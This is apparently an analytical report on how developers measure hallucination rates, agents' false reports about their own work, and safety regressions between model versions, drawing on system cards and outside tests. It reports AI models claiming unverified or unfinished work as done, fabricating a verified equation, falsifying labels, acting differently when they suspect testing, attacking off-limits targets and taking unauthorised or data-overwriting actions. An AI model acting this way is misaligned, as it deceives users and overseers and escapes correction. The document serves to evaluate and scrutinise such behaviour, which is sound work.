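OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. Both are clear improvements on their predecessors. The last column is a useful check, since a model could lower its rate per response by saying less. The newer models did make fewer correct claims per response, but the share of wrong claims also fell, so brevity can't explain the whole improvement.

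The two error rates have different denominators and also count different things. The rate per claim counts every incorrect claim, while the rate per response counts only responses with a major one. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% error rate imply about one wrong claim for every three responses, but only about one response in 21 contained a major error. Most of the wrong claims must therefore have been minor, or many must have been in the same few responses.

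OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The prompts were again representative of ChatGPT conversations, and the judge could search the web to check claims. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors". OpenAI's hallucination section does not report how often the judge errs. The following rates for the three models compared come from an article on the news site Aigazine, because OpenAI's written account does not give them.

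| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine described the fall in GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate as a drop of roughly 30% to 40% and one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI described it much more modestly. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline and the measure. Measured by responses, GPT-5.2 Thinking did 34% better than GPT-5.1 Thinking but only 21% better than GPT-5 Thinking, because GPT-5.1 Thinking had done worse than GPT-5 Thinking.

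If Aigazine's figures are right, they also conflict with OpenAI's results from August. GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain this, because the model would have to make far fewer errors overall but give more responses with serious ones. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the judge, the search settings, the way it split answers into claims, or the threshold for a major error. The model may have changed too, since OpenAI warns that its values for older models come from their latest versions.

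In OpenAI's December results, the hallucination rate was 7.3% for GPT-5 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The headline rates from the two models' separate releases, 4.8% for GPT-5 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2, suggest that ChatGPT became less reliable. The December results are better evidence because OpenAI tested both models in the same exercise.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. It did not say in the text whether this was a share of claims or of responses. If it was a share of claims, the rate is less reassuring for someone preparing a tax return, who needs the whole answer to be right. At 0.9% per claim, an answer with ten claims would have about a 9% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors are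 independent.

xAI used a related design when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It sampled information-seeking queries from its own production traffic, which leaves out conversations, such as requests for a poem, that contain few factual claims. A rate from such a sample will tend to be higher than a rate across all traffic, even for the same model.

### The move to conversations that users had flagged

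OpenAI's next headline figures covered a different set of prompts, those where users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI reported these results in its GPT-5.4 launch statement, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, has no hallucination section among its baseline evaluations. OpenAI added the new test to the system cards for its main reasoning models in April, with the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where it explained that it wanted to focus on cases where factual errors were harming the user experience. It has continued to use flagged conversations since, but has changed what it measures on them.

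| Release | Conversations | Result OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Representative | "On par with (or slightly better)" than predecessors |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Flagged by users | Claims 33% less likely to be false and responses 18% less likely to contain an error than with GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Claims 23% more likely to be correct and responses with an error 3% less frequent than with GPT-5.4 |
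| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and significantly fewer repeats of the reported errors |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly fewer repeats |

OpenAI's reason is sensible, and testing on flagged conversations also takes fewer responses to detect an improvement. Suppose a new model makes a fifth fewer errors than the old one. If 5.8% of the old model's responses contain an error, it takes about 5,800 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. On hard cases where the old model fails 40% of the time, about 560 from each are enough. For each flagged prompt, at least one user also noticed an error and took the trouble to report it.

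Readers can't infer the hallucination rate in production from the rate on flagged conversations, as OpenAI warns in the Astra card, and they can't safely infer the size of the improvement either. Suppose two models each give a false answer to 5% of all prompts, but the old one fails on questions about train times and the new one on questions about tax. Users of the old model flag its errors, so the test fills up with questions about train times. The new model does very well on these, yet someone who switches to it will get just as many false answers as before.

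Real models share many of their weaknesses, so the bias is probably much smaller than in this example. Its size depends on which model produced the flagged conversations. OpenAI says only that they came from users of its "prior models". If most came from the model in the comparison, the test favours its successor. Flagged conversations, like complaints, also overrepresent errors that users can easily spot. A wrong date for a football match will attract more reports than a plausible error in a summary of case law.

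GPT-5.5's results show why OpenAI needed both of its original measures. OpenAI's wording, "23% more likely to be correct", can be literally true only if GPT-5.4 got at least 19% of its claims wrong on this test. OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, which would match its wording for GPT-5.4. If so, the error rate per claim fell by 23%, while the share of responses with an error fell by only 3%. OpenAI says this gap arises because GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per response.

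Suppose the old model made ten claims per response, 5% of them false, and that errors were independent. About 40% of its responses would contain an error. If the new model's error rate per claim is 23% lower but it makes about 12.5 claims per response, the share of responses with an error falls by only 3%. The user gets more correct information but runs almost the same risk of being told something false. That helps someone who checks each claim in a research report, but does little for a customer who acts on the whole answer.

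In the next card, OpenAI described two measures for GPT-5.6: the share of responses with any error, and how often the model repeats the specific error that a user had reported. Neither is a rate per claim. The two can differ because a model can avoid the reported error and make another in its place. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so anyone who saw only the repeat rate would overestimate how much more reliable the answers had become.

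OpenAI also made a less visible change to its response measure. In 2025 it counted responses with at least one major error, and in 2026 it counted responses with any factual error. Even if OpenAI went back to using representative conversations, the new rates would not be comparable with the old ones unless it also restored the major-error threshold.

OpenAI's reported reduction in hallucinations for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, varied with the prompts tested. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a third-party collection of public claims, OpenAI said that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged, the reduction was 37.3%. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal tests and compare the two models, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.5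 Instant is wrong.

OpenAI still checks representative ChatGPT conversations for "fabricated facts" as part of its tests for deceptive behaviour. The GPT-5.5 results suggested an increase in these compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the same system card reported better factuality on flagged conversations. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the data had caused false positives, and said it would investigate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it called the overall rate of fabricated facts very low and acknowledged that its judge was less precise for this category than for others.

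To identify deceptive behaviour in ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI has its judge examine the model's chain of thought. This can expose a fabrication when the chain of thought shows that the model is making something up, as with Sonnet 5 and the water heaters. A date that the model gets wrong by mistake leaves no such evidence, though it misinforms the user just as much. The check is therefore not a substitute for the hallucination rates that OpenAI published in 2025.

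### Which rates can be compared

The most reliable comparisons are between models that one organisation tested at the same time, with the same prompts, tools and judge. OpenAI's August 2025 results meet that standard for GPT-5 and its predecessors, as do Anthropic's AA-Omniscience results for the Claude models. Even these comparisons can favour one model, as those based on the flagged conversations may.

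Comparisons between one developer's successive releases are weaker, because each new card may bring a new test. OpenAI's 33% reduction in false claims and the 23% figure that followed can be combined only if both releases used the same set of flagged conversations and the 23% also refers to a reduction in false claims. Under those assumptions, GPT-5.5 would have about half the rate of GPT-5.2, but the actual rate for each model would still be unknown.

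Comparing different developers' own figures is even less reliable. The 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and the rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking are almost no help in deciding which model to trust, because Anthropic gave its model difficult questions and no tools, while OpenAI let its model search the web and drew the prompts from everyday use. Independent leaderboards are more useful because they give every model the same test, but operators still need to check how closely that test matches their agent's task. An operator whose agent answers from company documents should give more weight to Vectara's results than to those of Artificial Analysis. Neither leaderboard tests models with the operator's own prompt, tools or customers.

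None of these tests can show whether a live product has become more or less truthful since last month. That would take a regular series of results, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes. Anthropic issues a system card with each major model release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards and addenda for particular products and updates, and its transparency reports cover data requests, content moderation and child safety. Google's and xAI's figures have also come out with new models. A buyer who wants to know how an agent performs six months after release has to rely on a launch-day test or run a new one.

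OpenAI could start such a series with few new methods. It already draws uniform samples of ChatGPT traffic, and in 2025 it had a judge that could check factual claims in them. Each quarter it could publish the share of responses with a major error, the sample size and the judge's own error rates. Whenever it changed the prompts or the judge, it would need to grade one batch of responses by both the old and new methods, so readers could separate changes in the measurement from changes in the product. ChatGPT's rate would still not apply to the parcel company's agent, but it would give operators and their customers a baseline they have lacked since OpenAI switched to flagged conversations.

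## False reports by agents about their own work

If an agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the customer can check it on the courier's website. The customer has no similar way to check the agent's claim to have contacted the courier, because the agent's message is usually the only account of its work that the customer sees. Even the operator would have to open the trace to find out whether the agent made contact. Checking a report can also mean redoing the task, which defeats the purpose of delegating it.

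Later steps may also build on a false report. Suppose the parcel agent writes "£40 refund issued" in its memory after the refund tool has failed. When the customer comes back a week later, the agent reads the note and rejects the claim as a duplicate. A reviewer who sampled only the second conversation would find nothing wrong, because the agent followed its instructions correctly given the note. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If 1% of steps produced a false report and the errors were independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks would contain at least one.

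In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it pays special attention to models misrepresenting their work because this interferes with human supervision and may point to a wider tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety.

### Kinds of false report

| False report | What the parcel agent might write | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool result | "Your parcel is at the Leeds depot," after the tracking system returned nothing | The tool's logged output |
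| Claim of finished work | "Your £40 is on its way," after the refund tool failed | The logged error, or the company's ledger |
| Claim of verification | "I've confirmed your address with the courier," without doing so | The missing tool call, or a rerun of the check |
| Promise of background work | "I'll keep watching this and message you tomorrow," with no means of doing so | The absence of any scheduled job |

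Of these false reports, an invented tool result is the most like an ordinary hallucination, and Anthropic's measure of "input hallucination" covers it. A false claim that work is finished does harm because people stop following up. A customer who expects £40, for example, stops asking for it. A false claim that work has been verified can do more damage, because nobody else then sees a reason to check it.

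In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defines an unsupported promise of background work as a claim that the agent will keep working, monitor something or deliver a result after the current turn, when it has no mechanism for doing so. Such a promise is misleading as soon as the agent makes it, and it is easy to miss in a trace because the trace may contain no failed step.

### OpenAI's coding and search tests

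OpenAI reports two tests of this behaviour in the Astra card. The coding test measures how often the model's final response misleads the user about completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still in progress. At maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model think longest, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. The search test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

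The search test checks only whether a model says it could not search, so a model could pass with an invented answer or fail with a correct one from memory. The test is still useful to operators because tools break, and a customer who reads "I couldn't look that up" knows to try elsewhere.

An operator cannot tell from either ratio how common the behaviour is. A fourfold fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI charts the underlying rates, but it deliberately chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in production.

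OpenAI also ran both tests without its standard developer prompt, which it includes in all its own products and which is meant to prevent this kind of deception. The tests therefore overstate how often people who use ChatGPT or Codex would be deceived. The parcel company connects through the API and writes its own system prompt, so the test results may be closer to what its customers get. The company could check by disconnecting its tracking tool in a test environment and replaying a few hundred enquiries.

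Later in September, OpenAI revised the tests slightly and added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Older model compared with newer model | Coding test: older model's rate | Search test: older model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, original tests | 4 times as high | 10 times as high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, revised tests | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
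| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, revised tests | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

The table does not establish that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra, because the tests changed between the first row and the second. Such revisions can change a model's score. On another test in the same set, which measures how often a model tries to get around a blocked command, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 5% on the original version and 7.3% on the revised one.

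### GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and inside OpenAI

In July, OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The replays showed no calculator hacking, a deceptive use of the browsing tool that first emerged in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The predicted reduction passed the same lenient significance test as OpenAI's forecast for sexual content, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

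But the same card acknowledges that OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results when the company's own staff used it. In one case, the model edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to a summary by OpenAI's monitor, the model knew that it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model checked the script and found that it set the result to the known answer instead of deriving it from the integral.

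A check of that kind returns the expected number whether the equation is right or wrong, and a colleague who reran the script would see the same output. To find the problem, the colleague would have to read the code, or change the integral and notice that the answer stayed the same. If nobody had asked, anyone who built on the draft would have treated the equation as settled.

The 30% forecast can be accurate despite the fabrications staff saw, because it applies to ChatGPT conversations and staff used the model as a coding agent. They often ran it at the highest reasoning efforts, where OpenAI found it more persistent than GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that this persistence explains part of the misbehaviour, and it saw stronger effects when the system prompt urged the model to keep going. It calls the absolute rates low but advises people to supervise the model's work, particularly on long tasks.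 A parcel company that tells its agent to resolve every claim without involving staff would be wise to plan for the behaviour seen inside OpenAI rather than rely on the improvement forecast for ChatGPT.

### Results from Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google

Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulation, the model had to label data for research into AI models' welfare. According to OpenAI's Astra card, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 46%, but even 27% is more than 100 times Astra's rate.

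When Apollo later questioned Astra, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo does not treat the low rate as substantial evidence that Astra is honest. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that suspects it is being tested may report its work more carefully than it would for a customer.

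Anthropic has tested how honestly its models summarise their own coding work, a measure close to OpenAI's coding measure. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the gap probably reflects the class of model, since Fable is a larger and more expensive line than Sonnet. Anthropic places Sonnet 5, the direct successor to Sonnet 4.6, behind its recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment.

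Other accounts of Anthropic's cards also report improvement. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi judged that honesty had improved "especially" in agentic work. Both accounts interpret tests that Anthropic ran on its own models, so they add no independent measurement.

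Test awareness is a problem for Anthropic's results too. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but it saw only modest effects on behaviour. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

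Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is a poor basis for comparison. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi described it as a brief overview that mentioned many tests without giving their results, and made the same complaint, less strongly, about Anthropic's much longer card. The accuracy scores Google published don't measure whether the model reports its own work truthfully, because a model can answer factual questions accurately and still report running a check that it skipped.

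### The dispute over the word "deception"

Deceiving someone normally means misleading them on purpose, but OpenAI's "Coding Deception" test counts misleading statements in the final response, whatever their cause. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes both truthfulness, which means asserting only what the model believes, and non-deception, which means not creating false impressions, for example through framing. After the refund tool times out, the parcel agent could write "I have sent your refund request to our payments system". The sentence is true and the agent may believe it, but the customer will expect money that is not coming.

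There is a good case for treating many false reports as errors rather than lies. OpenAI examined the few promises of background work that GPT-5.6 Sol still made in testing and found that the model's reasoning often included a plan to avoid such promises, but the final answer made them anyway. When tools failed, the model's reasoning often treated the failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, but the model then presented unverified work as complete. This looks more like losing track than lying. Treating these reports as errors also draws attention to problems an operator can fix, such as a tool that fails silently or a prompt that leaves no room to report a problem.

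When several agents work on one task, it may be impossible to tell which of them intended what. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports a complaint by Keeper, a matchmaking company that used Claude to work on its software. By Keeper's account, Claude told an engineer that the system would keep members' stated preferences about skin tone. Hours later, one of its agents recommended that a human decide, another deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". About four weeks later, Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included. The next day, a different agent applied the rule against skin tone to a new task.

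Anthropic denies that Claude sabotages code. The audit behind the complaint also began with a leading question, because Keeper's chief executive asked a Google model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's work. But if the timeline is right, Keeper received false reports, whether or not any single agent both knew about the deletion and meant to hide it.

The equation example supports the case for misconduct because the monitor's summary describes a model that knew the verification had not happened and decided to record it anyway. OpenAI found more explicit evidence in GPT-5.5. When its tools failed, the model more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

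Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Section 4a* reports that researchers regularly found representations of concealment and rule violation active in Mythos Preview during actions that broke the rules, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. dave-engineer.pages.dev's *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) makes a similar argument about an omission that Opus 4.5 appears to have recognised as deception and made anyway. An active representation of concealment is weaker evidence than a stated plan, because a model might also represent concealment when it merely notices that something looks suspicious.

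In 20,000 further runs, Apollo's prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, and Astra falsified no labels. The earlier rate of 0.17% would have produced about 34 false labels. The falsification therefore depended on what the model had read about the consequences, which is hard to explain as random slips. This doesn't prove intent, because a warning about the harm from bad data could also make a careless model more careful.

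Rates should include every false report, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. A monitor that looked for a plan to mislead would catch GPT-5.5 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even if both sent a customer the same false message, because GPT-5.5 was more likely to write the plan down.

Intent affects how far an operator can trust a measured rate of false reports. If the reports come from random slips, a sample of checked work gives a fair estimate of the rest. If the model makes fewer false reports when there are signs that its work will be checked, the sample will understate the rate in unchecked work. An operator can test for this by checking some completed tasks against its own ledgers and tool logs, with nothing in the prompt or tools to signal the check, and comparing the result with the rate in its announced tests.

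## Safety regressions between one version and the next

An operator that has measured its agent's failure rate has to measure it again when it switches to a new model. Developers also compare each release with the previous one, and the results in their system cards are the main public evidence of safety regressions.

### How a developer finds a regression

The developer gives the old and new models the same prompts, grades the replies, and compares the share that each model got right. It then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If the difference looks real, the developer must decide whether to delay the release, add a safeguard, or publish the result and release the model anyway.

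OpenAI's main test of this kind is Production Benchmarks, which uses challenging prompts. A score of 0.8 means 80% of the model's replies contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that its three new models performed much like their predecessors in every category except gore, which covers graphic or gratuitously gory content but not help with violence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 on gore, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708, and the cheaper Terra and Luna scored 0.600 and 0.585.

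OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in the gore test, but the scores allow an estimate. Each of the seven gore scores in OpenAI's table, including those for four older models, equals a whole number divided by 65, rounded to three decimal places, and no smaller number of prompts fits them all. If the test had 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 13, Sol 19, Terra 26 and Luna 27.

For two separate samples of $n$ prompts each, the usual test is:

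$$z = \frac{p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' scores and $\bar{p}$ is their average. A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 65 prompts, $z$ is 2.5 for Terra, 2.7 for Luna and 1.2 for Sol, so Sol's result alone would not establish a regression.

The models answered the same prompts, however, and a paired test can make use of that:

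$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

$b$ is the number of prompts that the old model passed and the new one failed, and $c$ is the number that the old model failed and the new one passed. Sol failed six more prompts than GPT-5.5. That fall is significant if $b$ is 6 and $c$ is 0 ($z$ = 2.4), but not if $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 4 ($z$ = 1.6). An exact test, which is better for such small numbers, gives the same results. OpenAI could publish $b$ and $c$ without revealing any conversation, and readers could then check its conclusion.

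OpenAI was probably right to treat the drop as real, since all three new models scored lower, but it still released them. The category is narrow, and ChatGPT further restricts gore for users OpenAI believes are under 18.

### Why the tests leave out the safeguards

OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the filters and other system-level safeguards it uses in its products. It says it does this to make sure the model's underlying behaviour is acceptable. A filter can fail or miss a new kind of request, and operators who use the model through the API may not have every protection ChatGPT has.

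Testing without safeguards also makes regressions easier to detect. Suppose a model's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and a filter catches 90% of the failures. The failure rate users see would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting the doubling takes about 2,300 prompts per model without the filter and about 23,000 with it.

The drawback is that the result doesn't describe what users get. In the Astra card, OpenAI published results with and without the safeguard for a set of deliberately difficult tasks in simulated workplace software. The safeguard was a confirmation policy that instructed the model when to stop and ask for approval. The table gives the share of tasks with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data.

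| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra's rate is less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy, but more than a third with the policy, which is the default for users. The improvement is large either way, but a user who read only the first column would overestimate it.

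Comparisons between versions are only fair if both models have the same safeguards. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model OpenAI released in November 2026, stayed within its authorised targets in 99.93% of tests without a deployment prompt and 100% with one. The rate for its predecessor was 94.49% without a prompt. With no prompt for either model, the failure rate therefore fell from 5.51% to 0.07%.

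OpenAI's test of whether a coding agent overwrites a user's data is harder to compare fairly between versions. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Sol avoided overwriting data in 83% of tasks, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had the extra prompts in this comparison, some of the drop may come from removing them.

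OpenAI described Sol's result as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's and pointed out that both models completed 44% of tasks correctly without overwriting anything. That combined score can stay the same when a model overwrites more data but makes fewer other mistakes, so the first score matters more to a user who has lost a file.

### Regressions in other releases

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, compared the new versions with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compared two new voice models with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. This table converts the lower scores into failure rates on the difficult test prompts.

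| Test | Models compared | Failures, old model | Failures, new model | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) and GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 3.3% | 9.9% | Statistically significant, but no increase in online tests |
| Sexual content | Same | 3.0% | 8.6% | An exception to comparable performance |
| Gore | Same | 17.3% | 23.5% | An exception to comparable performance |
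| Emotional reliance, voice | Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live-1 | 12% | 18% | Slight, not statistically significant |
| Sexual content, voice | Advanced Voice Mode mini and GPT-Live-1 mini | 3% | 5% | Slight, not statistically significant |

The self-harm result is the most serious. OpenAI's score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, which means the share of messages that broke the rules tripled. OpenAI went ahead with the release because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with live users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. They could both be right, since the simulated conversations are much harder than typical ones. But OpenAI didn't publish the size or failure rates of the live experiments, so readers can't tell whether they could have detected a tripling.

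OpenAI said it applies an extra safeguard to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. The update also reduced ChatGPT's factual error rates by roughly 60% with Sol, but the model became worse on several safety tests.

Some regressions don't lower a model's score on a fixed test. OpenAI says in the Astra card that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges the model's alignment risk to be very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Such a judgement depends on what a model can do as well as how it behaves, so the risk can rise even if no test score falls.

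In 2025, Google disclosed a safety regression in the model card for the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Google's automated tests, the model broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. Google attributed part of the increase to false positives. It published the changes but not the underlying rates.

A developer's tests can also miss a regression that an outside tester finds. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI warned that the result did not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

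In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which another language model simulated all the systems. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, so these are not rates for Astra as customers use it. OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order, but it also ran without cyber safeguards, so their absence cannot explain the difference. The different scenarios are a likelier explanation.

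### The choice of baseline

Whether a result counts as a regression depends on which older model the developer compares it with. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the Instant model had regressed slightly on mental health compared with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but still did better than the August version. Reporting both comparisons is good practice because it shows readers the recent decline as well as the overall improvement since August.

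OpenAI's August 2026 card gives scores for several older versions but compares the new Sol only with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. On the test for sexual content involving minors, Sol scored 0.922 and the June version 0.939, and OpenAI found no significant difference. The May version had scored 0.991, so the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 7.8% between the May version and Sol. OpenAI did not report whether that overall change was significant. On gore, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.812, the original GPT-5.5 Instant 0.604, the June version 0.827 and the new Sol 0.765. OpenAI could have reported a large improvement if it had compared Sol with the original GPT-5.5 Instant instead of the June version.

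The same problem affects reports on GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the scope of its task and admit its limitations. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, also compares Terra with newer models. In a simulation of 48,690 tasks, Terra received 42% fewer high-severity flags than GPT-6 Sol, but it had higher rates than GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra in several milder categories, including concealed uncertainty, leaked data and destructive actions.

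In another test, in which several agents worked on code, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 samples (13.75%), compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If Sol also had 80 samples, that is 11 cases against one, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Customers upgrading from GPT-5.6 Terra may well get a safer agent, but those who switch from GPT-6.1 Sol to save money may get a less safe one.

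### When "not statistically significant" is a good defence

A non-significant result means chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference as large as the one observed. It doesn't mean the models are equally safe. To rule out a regression that matters, the test has to be large enough to detect one.

OpenAI gives no sample sizes for GPT-Live-1, whose score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. In an unpaired test at the 5% level, that fall would be significant with about 270 prompts or more, so the test was probably smaller. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 16 points to a gain of 4, which is too wide to show that the model is no worse. If a test of 5,000 prompts showed a fall from 0.88 to 0.87, that wouldn't be significant either, but the interval would run from a fall of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The developer could then fairly say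 that any regression was small.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for discounting the two voice regressions. Among the 12 comparisons on prompts from real users, six scores rose, four stayed the same and two fell, and some small falls are likely by chance. On a separate test with synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91. But OpenAI says that good results on the synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use. It also chose the real prompts from cases that the older models had handled badly, which should favour the new model, so a fall on that test is more worrying than the same fall on neutrally chosen prompts.

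Several falls in scores can suggest a general decline even when most are not significant individually. In its August card, OpenAI reported 15 scores for both the new Sol and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on its general tests of text, images and long conversations. Sol scored lower on 13, but OpenAI identified only three of those falls as exceptions or significant regressions. If each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least 13 moving in the same direction would be under 1%. The scores are not fully independent, since one change in training could affect many of them. Five of the six scores on tests of behaviour towards teenagers rose. The 13 falls still suggest a modest general decline on the adult tests, which readers would miss if they looked at each category separately.

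The teen results raise another doubt about the phrase. OpenAI said it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, yet the eating disorders score had risen from 0.635 to 0.808 since June. An unpaired test with more than about 50 prompts would have found that gain significant. Taken literally, OpenAI's statement implies that the test was small enough to miss a 17-point fall as well. But OpenAI may have meant only the categories in which it had not claimed a gain.

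### When "absolute rates remain low" is a good defence

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledged that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, but added that "absolute rates remain low". Absolute rates are useful context for headlines about a failure doubling or tripling, because a rate can triple and still be very low.

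The defence depends on a rate measured in conditions close to ordinary use, which an evaluation on challenging prompts cannot provide. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are a better basis for it.

Whether a regression is acceptable also depends on the volume of use and the harm from each failure. Suppose the share of conversations in which an agent takes an unrequested action rises from 0.02% to 0.06%. The parcel company, with 15,000 conversations a month, would go from three such actions to nine. It can absorb nine unrequested £40 refunds, but even three deletions of customer records may be too many. For a developer that handles a billion conversations, the same rise would mean 400,000 more unrequested actions. A developer that argues a regression is acceptable should therefore give both rates and say how severe the failures were.

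### Why the scores don't form a series

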